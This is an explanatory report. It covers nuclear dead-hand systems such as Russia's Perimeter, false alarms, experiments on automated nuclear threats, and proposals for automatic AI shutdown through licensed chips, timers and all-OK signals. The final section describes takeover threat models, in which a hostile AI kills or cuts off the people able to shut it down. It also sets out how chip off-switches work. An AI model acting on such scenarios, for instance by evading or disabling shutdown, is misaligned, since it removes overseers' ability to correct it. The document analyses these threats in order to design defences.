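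In an earlier fault, in the mid-1970s, equipment automatically sent about 30 command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. One missile division obeyed, and the other centres recognised the mistake. Podvig has elsewhere called this an erroneous preliminary command, following Yarynich, who first described the incident, but he explains in a note to the 2025 paper that Yarynich used the term differently. The order raised the forces' readiness but did not enable a launch.

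### Checking the alarms against Perimeter's conditions

Perimeter's command missiles can launch only after a leader has switched the system on, its sensors have detected a nuclear explosion, and contact with the leadership has been lost. The table covers a hypothetical case in which such a system was in place during each alarm, including the American ones.

| Alarm | Might leaders have switched it on? | Any sign of an explosion? | Leaders silent? |
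|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alert order, mid-1970s | No, the mistaken order only raised readiness | No | No |
| NORAD test software, 1979 | Possibly, as Brzezinski was about to call the president | No | No |
| NORAD chip, June 1980 | Unlikely, as officers soon distrusted the data | On one screen, but not from any sensor | No |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Possibly, if every level of command had believed the alarm | No | No |
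| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Possibly, if Yeltsin really was consulted | No | No |

A false radar or satellite warning alone therefore could not have set off Perimeter. At worst, it could have prompted leaders to switch the system on.

A carelessly designed dead hand could lose this protection. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, a screen, probably the Pentagon's, listed 220 missiles that "had already impacted". A system that relied on the warning computers for reports of explosions could have treated that list as confirmation of an attack.

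Separate explosion sensors avoid the problem, and the United States once had a network of them. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, the network covered about 100 military sites and cities, with sensors on buildings and telephone poles that could send a warning before the blast destroyed them. The sensors did not react to lightning, sunlight or electrical surges. They could not trigger a launch, and one of their purposes was to help leaders avoid launching by mistake.

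### What could meet all the conditions

*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's 2016 paper for RAND, contains a fault tree for a mistaken Perimeter launch. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back through everything that must go wrong to cause it. In Barrett's, Russian leaders perceive a crisis and switch Perimeter on. A meteor or a terrorist's nuclear bomb then explodes near Moscow and looks like part of an American attack. Communications with the leadership fail at about the same time, and the operator lets the launch go ahead.

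An exploding meteor can look like a nuclear explosion at first. In October 1990, American satellites recorded a blast over the central Pacific, equal to more than a thousand tons of TNT, as a possible nuclear explosion. The Defense Department took several months to establish that it was an asteroid. According to Barrett, an average of about eight meteor explosions at least this large occur worldwide each year, including one at least 20 times as large.

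If meteor explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one equal to at least a thousand tons of TNT occurs within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. If Perimeter is on for one month in every 20 years, such an explosion will happen while it is on about once in half a million years, even before counting the need for a communications failure. If sensors anywhere in Russia could meet the condition, this would happen about once in 900 years. A meteor also produces no radioactivity, which Perimeter's sensors are said to check for, so meteors are probably not the main danger.

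A nuclear bomb is harder to rule out, because it could produce every sign the sensors look for and also cut the lines to the leadership. In Barrett's scenario, Russian leaders have already switched Perimeter on in a crisis when terrorists explode a bomb near Washington and, two minutes later, another near Moscow. The officer in the bunker feels the second blast and sees that the lines are dead, but knows nothing about the first. He has an hour in which he can launch, and no further information to help him decide. The equipment has correctly detected an explosion and the loss of contact with the leadership, but neither fact identifies the attacker. Barrett also considers an attack by a third country, such as China, which might deliberately strike communications.

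### When safeguards fail together

Separate conditions protect best when they fail independently. Suppose that in a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a false explosion, and the links to the leadership have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one crisis in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single event that causes both, the total risk is about 100 times higher. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables or misleads several parts that the designers had treated as independent.

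In late 1961, a communications fault caused a false alarm in the United States. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), an article for the *Washington Star*, describes how lights at Strategic Air Command's headquarters indicated trouble at the two radar stations that watched the Arctic for missiles. Officers knew that an attacker might destroy the stations first. When they tried to call air defence headquarters in Colorado, those lines were dead too. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his alert bombers to the runways. The lines came back after about four minutes. They were supposed to back each other up, but they all ran through one point, where the fault occurred.

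This came closer to meeting Perimeter's conditions than any of the better-known alarms, although one condition, an explosion, was missing. The Berlin crisis was at its height, so a leader might already have switched such a system on. Important links had also gone silent, though not those to the president.

A crisis can also cause a communications failure by itself. The Press' *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* (1981) reported a GAO finding that the American military's worldwide command network had failed repeatedly in crises because its computers could not handle the volume of traffic. The GAO gave few details, but this kind of failure matters for a dead hand because the crisis that leads leaders to switch it on also makes them more likely to lose contact with it.

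Adding more sensors helps with only some faults. Both countries' warning systems use both satellites and radar to detect an attack, which screens out errors that affect only one of them. Barrett points out that this could not have stopped the false alarms of 1980, because the chip corrupted the messages after the sensor stage.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan treated such incidents as "normal accidents". The sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined the term, argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in some systems because their parts interact in ways nobody planned for and one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety equipment can make this worse by adding more parts. NORAD's stream of zeros, meant to show that the circuit was working, made it possible for the chip to cause a false alarm. In another case, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a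 bear climbing a fence set off a security alarm, which triggered the wrong klaxon at another base, and crews prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors.

After the alarms of 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that there might be more, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The National Security Archive contrasts this with Sagan's view that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. People did stop every alarm, which supports Brown, but investigators kept discovering weaknesses only after they had caused trouble, which supports Sagan. Decades without a disaster can't refute normal accident theory, because the theory doesn't predict how often one should happen.

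### Waiting instead of launching on warning

Yarynich defended Perimeter on the grounds that it made false alarms less dangerous. Thompson's *Wired* article gives his argument in a passage quoted in The Daily Parker's *Or, How I Learned To Stop Worrying* (2009). Without a dead hand, a leader who sees an ambiguous warning may fear that waiting means dying before he can order retaliation. Switching on a dead hand lets him wait, because retaliation will follow a real attack even if he is dead. If the warning turns out to be a flock of geese, nothing happens. Yarynich said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

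He is right that, for any single false alarm, switching on Perimeter is safer than launching, because Perimeter starts a nuclear war only if an explosion and a loss of contact follow. Barrett similarly suggests that the most important audience for the system may have been Soviet generals, who needed enough confidence in retaliation to give up a pre-emptive attack or launch on warning.

How much safety Perimeter added depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. Podvig says they had already considered launch on warning and rejected it. Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough, and planners expected enough weapons to survive an attack. One document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If the leaders were going to wait anyway, Perimeter restrained them less than Yarynich believed.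 It may still have helped them keep to a policy of waiting, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order them to launch.

Leaders are also more willing to use an option that feels safe. Podvig notes that because the preliminary command is not a launch order, the threshold for issuing it is not prohibitively high. A leader might therefore switch on a dead hand in response to warnings that would never have persuaded him to launch. Each time, he would risk a false trigger, probably during a crisis. Blair called the risk of an accidental launch by the Soviet system "impossible to know" but thought it clearly increased in a nuclear crisis.

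Russia has Perimeter but has not renounced launch on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the old preference for waiting probably survives. But if Russia did launch on warning, it would risk acting on a false alarm, which Perimeter was supposed to prevent, on top of any risk from Perimeter itself.

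### Where automation does the most damage

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a person or a circuit takes the last step. He worries more about the earlier steps, in which people assess warnings and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Most known errors have occurred in assessing warnings, which requires interpreting ambiguous data within minutes. Computers already do much of this assessment. The United States can launch on warning, so a wrong assessment there could lead to a launch without any explosion to confirm an attack.

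The events of June 1980 are Podvig's main evidence that people can be present and still fail to exercise judgement. Officers could see from the satellites and radars that there was no attack, yet they kept responding to a screen of random numbers. None of their checklists had an option for distrusting the machine. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have settled the question if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

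In his later paper on the Soviet alarms, Podvig lists the equipment's poor reliability among the factors that reduced the danger. Operators expected malfunctions, so they were quick to suspect one. A more accurate system would produce fewer false alarms, but its operators might be more likely to believe the ones that remained.

Podvig is persuasive about the early steps but probably too dismissive of the last one. When the mistaken alert order went out in the 1970s, almost all the command centres refused to follow it, but fully automatic equipment would have carried it out. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. An officer in Barrett's bunker could likewise wonder why an American attack had begun with a single bomb. He might launch anyway, as Thompson suspected most officers would, but a machine with no rule for this situation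 would have no way to hold back.

### How rare false triggers would have to be

Suppose that the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 without a dead hand and 1 in 5,000 with one. Suppose also that a false trigger would be exactly as bad as an attack. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The dead hand then reduces the yearly chance of an attack by

1/1,000 − 1/5,000 = 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250.

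To do more good than harm, it must produce false triggers less often than once in 1,250 years.

If leaders switch on a dead hand only in serious crises, say once in 20 years, all of the risk falls in those crises, and the risk in each can be at most 20 × 0.0008, or 1.6%. NORAD told the Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. If a dead hand were always on and each of these errors could trigger it, its other safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 3,000 of them.

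Little evidence shows whether Perimeter meets such a standard. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That was a design target, and it concerned unauthorised launches rather than false triggers. Perimeter has had no known false trigger in almost 42 years of service, but that record is statistically compatible with a yearly risk as high as about 7%, nearly 90 times the limit in the example. If leaders have seldom or never switched the system on, the record is even weaker evidence of how it would behave in a crisis.

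The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Unequal losses.** In the earlier two-move game, the two sides together lose 100 in an unanswered attack and 210 if the victim retaliates. If a false trigger also costs 210, because the innocent state strikes back, the limit tightens to one false trigger in about 3,600 years, or 0.55% for each crisis. If false triggers cost much less than the harm prevented, as they might with an automatic shutdown of AI systems, the limit loosens.
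- **Fewer launches on warning.** If Yarynich is right, the device also prevents some mistaken launches. Preventing one in 4,000 years would raise the allowance from one false trigger in 1,250 years to one in about 950.
- **The enemy's reaction.** An enemy that sees the device being switched on may fear an attack and strike first. The formula also treats every year alike, although the chances of an attack and of a false trigger probably rise together in a crisis.

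The result also depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If the dead hand reduced the yearly chance of attack only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250, false triggers would have to be rarer than once in 5,000 years, and each crisis could carry a false-trigger risk of no more than 0.4%.

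## Experiments on automated nuclear threats

The benefit of a dead hand depends on how an adversary reacts to it. There is little historical evidence about this, because no government has gone through a crisis knowing that a machine controlled its adversary's nuclear weapons. Researchers have instead asked volunteers how they would respond to imaginary crises. In the most direct test, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) surveyed members of the British public and Parliament about a Russian nuclear threat that a computer would carry out. The surveys tested Schelling's argument that people can strengthen a threat by giving up the ability to back out of it.

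### A Russian threat over Estonia

In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended five years earlier, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. Britain has promised to help defend Estonia, a fellow member of the NATO alliance, but Putin warns NATO to stay out. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote three versions of the warning:

- **Ambiguous.** Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. He does not mention nuclear weapons.
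- **Explicit and human-controlled.** Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Putin will make the final decision.
- **Explicit and automated.** The threat is the same, but Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. A computer will make the final decision.

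In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said how strongly they supported or opposed crossing it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would fire by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

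Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Everyone read the ambiguous warning first. Each member of the public then read one randomly chosen explicit threat, while the MPs read both, because comparing each person's own answers gives more precise results in a small sample. After the first survey, the researchers removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, partly because a real system might include an override. The change also made the two explicit threats more alike, so any remaining difference in responses would be more convincing.

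### The public and the MPs responded differently

The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one. "Not significant" means the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

| Question | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia fires if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
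| Willingness to back down | 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Higher, but not significant | Support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
| Chance that Russia fires by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

The public found the automated threat more believable in both surveys, but automation had a weaker effect on what people wanted to do. In the first survey, 42–47% supported crossing the line under the explicit threats. In the second, support did not clearly differ between those threats.

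In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the gain in credibility among the public at "over 13 percentage points". The journal article reports 12.3 points for the first survey and gives no figure for the second in its main text, so the larger number may come from the second survey. Both numbers measure a change in the average estimate of the risk, and many people's views may not have changed.

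Making the threat explicit also had a large effect, even without automation. In a 2025 version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz reported that 35% of the first public sample thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the ambiguous warning, compared with 56% for the explicit threats. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, willingness to back down was 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale after the automated threat than after the ambiguous warning, and 0.39 of those points came from making the threat explicit. But respondents always read the ambiguous warning first, so some of the change may reflect reading a second, more alarming version.

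The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. But someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should treat a confident estimate of 39% and an uncertain estimate of 39% the same way. The explanation works only if MPs particularly dislike not knowing the odds, as many people do.

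Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs might have found backing down easier to justify to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. This is plausible, but automation would then have given MPs an excuse rather than made the threat more credible. The result could also be due to chance. Nine points is only about ten of the 117 MPs, and a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in 50 such surveys.

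### Fear of accidents and the value of complying

Automation increased the public's fear of a mistaken launch by about as much as it increased the threat's credibility. In the earlier inequality, (p − q) × C > G, automation in the first survey raised p, the chance of punishment for attacking, by 12.3 points and q, the chance of punishment even without an attack, by more than 13. If these answers are taken at face value, NATO would gain no more safety by complying with the machine than by complying with Putin.

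The MPs' estimates show the same pattern. Under the human-controlled threat, they thought crossing the line would raise the risk of a nuclear strike by 12.2 percentage points, from 26.3% to 38.5%. Under the automated threat, the increase was 10.9 points. Based on these estimates, automation should have made them slightly more willing to cross the line, but it made them less willing.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents may itself persuade people to back down. The argument makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the system off, which would also reduce the risk of an accident. It makes less sense for a dead hand that stays on permanently. Respondents may also have reacted to how frightening the threat was without comparing the risks of defying it and backing down.

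Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to hurt Russia in other ways, for example by increasing British support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference between the two explicit threats on either question. Compared with the ambiguous warning, both explicit threats made the public more opposed to disarmament and more willing to increase defence spending significantly, so automation may have had little room to shift opinion further.

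### How far the surveys apply to a dead hand

Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which removed the suspicion of a bluff that a real enemy would have. Suppose the British public thought there was only an even chance that the system was on, and that if it was off, the threat was only as credible as a human-controlled one. The 12.3-point gain in credibility would then shrink to about 6 points.

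The threat also differed from a dead hand's because Russia was protecting an invasion, and its leader was alive and able to order a strike himself. After a decapitation strike, there might be no retaliation without a machine, so automation could make a much bigger difference. But surviving officers would have a stronger reason to retaliate for a nuclear attack than for NATO aircraft over Estonia, so automation might add less to the credibility of their threat. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that automation might help states that fear decapitation, but they did not test this.

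The trigger in the scenario is also far more dangerous than Perimeter's, because the Russian computer would fire on an early-warning signal without waiting for an explosion or for the leadership to go silent. The public's fear of accidents is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a system with stricter conditions.

Answering a survey is also very different from making a decision in a crisis, while advisers argue and new reports arrive. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey experiment and a war game, both about "tailored" nuclear weapons, which are designed for more limited uses. These weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the war game. The effects of automated threats might shrink in the same way.

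There are still reasons to take the surveys seriously. Public opinion can limit what leaders do, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. They also cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 162 pairs of experiments, in which political elites and the public usually responded in similar ways. But the MPs they surveyed did not share the public's view that automation made the threat more credible, and MPs are closer than the public to the people who would have to decide.

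### War games about disabling an enemy's nuclear command

A dead hand also has to work when an enemy is trying to disable it. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how people behave when they believe they can disable an enemy's nuclear command system, or that an enemy can disable theirs. Their war games divided 580 players, including students, military officers, diplomats and nuclear specialists, into 115 teams.

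Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, more severe crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly decided whether each team had a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether the neighbour had a way to hack theirs. Either attack would probably succeed, stopping the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

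| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, milder crisis | Used the hack, milder crisis | Used the hack, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbour, but was safe itself | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Could hack the neighbour and was vulnerable | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable, with no hack of its own | 28% | None provided | None provided | 0% |
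| Had neither | 28% | None provided | None provided | 0% |

The researchers found no evidence that fear of losing control of their weapons pushed teams to fire first, although they had expected that it might. Vulnerable teams without a hack of their own never used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. One player reported doubting whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

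Confidence in the hack was more dangerous. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans included the hack. Many players saw hacking as less escalatory than an air strike because they expected it to stay secret. Just over 30% of the teams that had no hack wrote one into their plans anyway. These results suggest that Soviet officials were right to worry about American attempts to disable Perimeter.

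Vulnerable teams often responded by making retaliation less dependent on their leaders. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" to make the neighbour less confident in its hack. Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour. A third planned to publicly "announce" that every nuclear site could launch independently if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The team itself put "announce" in quotation marks, which suggests it may have been planning to bluff.

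*Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an *Atlantic* article reposted by Reader Supported News, reports that Schneider was most unsettled by how often players wanted to fully automate launches. They rarely explained how they would do this or whether they could build the system before the crisis ended. Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams chose automation, so the games show that it appeals to some people under pressure, but not how widely.

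These two reactions could be disastrous together if a state that sees hacking as a quiet, limited way to prevent a nuclear attack uses it against a state that treats the loss of its command system as a reason to retaliate. Even under Perimeter's stricter rules, cutting the leadership's communications would help meet one of the conditions for a launch. An attacker who did not know about the dead hand could trigger retaliation unintentionally.

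The games could not show such a collision, because each team submitted its plan without facing an opponent. The hack was also unusually powerful, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unlikely to work so well unless a command system was highly centralised and had few backups. The 115 teams were divided among four groups, so the rates of nuclear use are also based on only a few decisions.

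Few other experiments address automated launch. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. Their knowledge of a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. However, the games varied AI use across the rival's whole national security system, so they did not test how players would respond to a machine with authority to launch. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and other funders to support more experimental war games on AI and nuclear decisions.

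### Policy proposals

In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz called the effects they found "meaningful but modest". They still thought some governments might be tempted to automate nuclear launch, and that an enemy would find a claim to have done so most believable from a state losing a war or an autocracy that distrusts its officers. They also argued that recent progress in AI had made automated launch more technically believable. That progress came after their surveys, so people today might find the threat more credible than the respondents did, or might trust the machine more and worry less about accidents.

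They suggest that states announce in advance that they will penalize any country found building an automated launch system, for example with economic sanctions. Enforcing this would require the same intelligence that an enemy needs to tell a real system from a bluff. A government could avoid this problem by also penalizing public claims to have such a system, whether or not they were true.

Schwartz and Horowitz also propose a binding international ban on automated launch, which each country would write into its own law. They admit that verifying compliance might be impossible, but expect countries to face worse consequences for cheating if they have made a formal promise. Such a ban would be clearer than the 2024 American and Chinese statement on human control. It would still allow Russia to run Perimeter with a crew in the bunker, and other countries would find it hard to tell if Russia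 switched the system to its automatic mode.

They want NATO to run its own war games on responding to an automated threat, but not to build such a system itself. Schneider and colleagues recommend command systems with fewer central hubs and more independent links, so that no single attack can disable the whole network. This would give a rival less reason to think a hack would work, and the owner less reason to hand the launch decision to a machine.

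## Proposals for the automatic shutdown of AI

An automatic shutdown commitment is a dead hand that would turn AI systems off. Nobody has built one on the scale its advocates propose. The published designs range from detailed circuit plans to a few paragraphs on an internet forum.

### Chips that need a licence to keep running

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. The most detailed plans would make these chips stop unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to work. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a "deadman's switch". The chips have to stop when no renewal arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

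Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block does some simple job that the chip cannot do without, such as addition, and keeps a count of how much work it may still do:

1. The count starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the body that issues licences.
3. If that body approves, it signs a licence that works only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its count.
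4. Each operation lowers the count by one. At zero the block stops working, and the chip becomes useless.

Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia.

A quicker version would put the counter in firmware, the software built into a chip. In an earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie aimed for a design that companies could install within a year, ideally even on chips they had already sold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for chips that slow down, rather than stop completely, when their licence lapses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND scheme in which such chips would fall to 1% of their normal performance.

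These designs leave open who should issue the licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give the job to governments or international bodies, which could then pause large AI projects by refusing to renew. The most specific proposal came from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggested that industrial AI chips should need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would not name particular chips, so the bodies could not keep one chip running without keeping them all running. Buterin wanted this rule because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws.

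Buterin called the scheme a soft pause button. According to Windows Central, he wanted to be able to cut the world's computing power by "~90-99% for 1-2 years" to give humanity more time to prepare. He left out consumer devices, and would support the scheme only if he became convinced that making people legally liable for harm was not enough. He intended officials to deliberately stop signing if an AI close to superintelligence started to look dangerous. But the scheme would also act as a dead hand, because the chips would stop within about a week if somebody killed those officials or cut them off.

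None of these proposals is close to deployment. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that off-switches built into chips were technically plausible but had no working prototype. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If companies started today, that point would come in mid-2032 at the earliest. He considers control by several signatories even more speculative. It also has no prototype, and nobody has decided what the chips should do if one signatory fails to respond.

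Some of the parts needed for automatic shutdown already exist. The H100 has secure hardware that can prove which software it is running, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. The American Congress is considering a much milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where advanced chips are but would not turn them off. Even so, the semiconductor industry's association called its tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could track its chips.

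### Machines that cannot outlast their makers

Contributors to online forums on AI safety have suggested simpler devices. One is a mechanical timer that cuts the power to a group of AI chips unless an operator resets it, for example once a week. Another is a data centre that cannot keep running without human labour. An AI that wiped out humanity would then lose the machines it needed, so the two would face mutual destruction, as nuclear powers do. AI already depends on people to some extent, because they run the power stations and data centres. The proposal would preserve this dependence as robots and software take over more of the work.

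This version has no sensors, signal or decision step, so a meteor or a broken cable mistaken for an attack cannot trigger it. It is also slow, since a well-stocked data centre might run for weeks after the last technician left. Its owners would also have to keep paying wages that competitors who automated the same jobs would avoid.

The most ambitious plan would put a "Kill-ASI" switch on every computer in the world. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) proposed it in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* as a safeguard against artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people at most things. People could activate the switch by radio or over the internet, and it would also activate itself if the device stopped receiving a regular "All-OK" signal. They included the automatic trigger partly to answer a worry they attribute to Elon Musk, that a hostile AI could kill the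 people with the authority to shut it down, as a decapitation strike would in a nuclear war.

Of all these proposals, theirs is closest in purpose to a dead hand, because they meant it to deter. They wanted any superintelligence to know that its destruction was guaranteed if humanity died. As an assurance, AI systems that obeyed the law could keep backups in protected "shelters" and return after a general shutdown. But the plan needs new hardware in every device and matching laws in every country, and in an emergency people would have to destroy any device that lacked the switch.

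| Proposal | What sets it off | What stops | Who bears the cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips (Petrie) | The licence runs out | The chips it covers | Owners of the chips and users of their services | Design on paper, no working prototype |
| Weekly signatures (Buterin) | Any of three bodies fails to sign | Most industrial AI computing | AI users in every country | Idea |
| Power timer | Nobody resets it | One group of chips | Customers of that data centre | Idea, though the parts are ordinary |
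| Data centre that needs people | The staff are gone | That data centre, gradually | Its owners, from the first day | Idea |
| All-OK signal (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy) | A device misses the signal | AI on every device | Makers and owners of all devices | Idea |

### Switches that people operate

Most official proposals keep the decision with a person. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. The paper proposes that the world build an "Off Switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI everywhere, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, and it could choose between several levels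 of shutdown depending on the danger.

A bill before the US Congress would create a national version. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reported in July that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off models that cost at least $100 million to train. Companies could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The European Union's AI Act also relies on people. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes its requirement that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar.

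A person controlling the shutdown switch can ask whether the silence comes from a hostile AI or a cut cable, but that person has to be alive, in contact, correctly informed and willing to act. Barnett and Scher warn that pressing the switch too late would mean humanity loses. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that people may also misjudge how dangerous a system is, or may not want to give up what it does for them.

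Officials could use licensed chips as a human off switch by refusing to renew the licences after seeing something alarming. The same chips would act as a dead hand if the licences lapsed because no officials were left to renew them. The designers' main choice is what should happen when nobody makes a decision.

### How shutdown differs from nuclear retaliation

Unlike nuclear retaliation, shutting down an AI can interrupt the harm it is doing as well as punish the AI, provided the AI runs on computers that the shutdown mechanism controls. The mechanism is therefore worth having even if the threat of shutdown deters nobody.

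This changes the credibility problem. Suppose an AI has begun something that has caused people a loss of 40 so far and will cause a total loss of 100 if it continues. Shutting it down adds a loss of S, because people lose its services. They lose 40 + S if they shut it down and 100 if they don't, so shutting it down is better for them whenever S is less than 60. If S is 5, the comparison is 45 against 100, whereas in the two-move nuclear game it was 110 against 100. The threat to shut the AI down is therefore believable without a machine, which helps only if the people who would act are dead, cut off, deceived or too slow.

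S could grow. If hospitals use AI to decide who needs a bed, grid operators use it to balance supply and demand, and banks use it to screen payments, shutting it down could kill people and stop wages from arriving. At S = 80, the comparison is 120 against 100. Like the victim of a nuclear attack, people would then have good reason to back down after the harm had begun. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy foresaw this. They feared that officials would stop enforcing the law against AI to avoid losing AI services.

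An automatic mechanism could make the threat credible again, because it would carry out the threat whatever the value of S. But the threatened action would be disastrous, and it would be just as disastrous if triggered by mistake. Automation therefore adds most to credibility when a false trigger would do the most harm.

Keeping S low would be better. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy wanted every AI service to have a basic version that works with the superintelligence switched off. This is sensible but expensive, because a hospital would have to maintain a second system and keep staff in practice with it, perhaps for decades, without needing it. Lawmakers have also considered the effects of a shutdown. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes a provision from a California bill that would have required developers carrying out a full shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.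 The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Operators can find out how large S is by switching off one data centre on a quiet night and seeing which services fail, whereas a country can rehearse nuclear retaliation only with a few test flights. Unlike a missile launch, a mistaken shutdown can be stopped by restarting the chips, and it would not provoke a foreign government into firing back. But most of the people it hurt would be patients, bank customers and others who had no say in running the AI.

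### Choosing the trigger

A missed signal is the simplest trigger and needs almost no judgement. Perimeter also requires other conditions, but a missed signal alone would shut down licensed chips at any time.

Under Buterin's proposal, the chips stop if any one of three bodies fails to provide its weekly signature. If each body signed on time in 999 weeks out of 1,000, an accidental shutdown would happen about once every six years. If two signatures were enough, and the bodies failed independently, it would happen about once in 6,400 years. But then no body could impose a pause alone, and the chips running a dangerous AI would keep working as long as any two bodies continued to sign.

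Designers could instead require a second sign of trouble, as the Soviet engineers did. Such a sign would be hard to find, because an AI seizing power might produce nothing as distinctive as a nuclear explosion. Some forum writers suggest a trigger based on excessive use of computing power, which is easy to measure, but a legitimate project or a busy day could also cause a surge.

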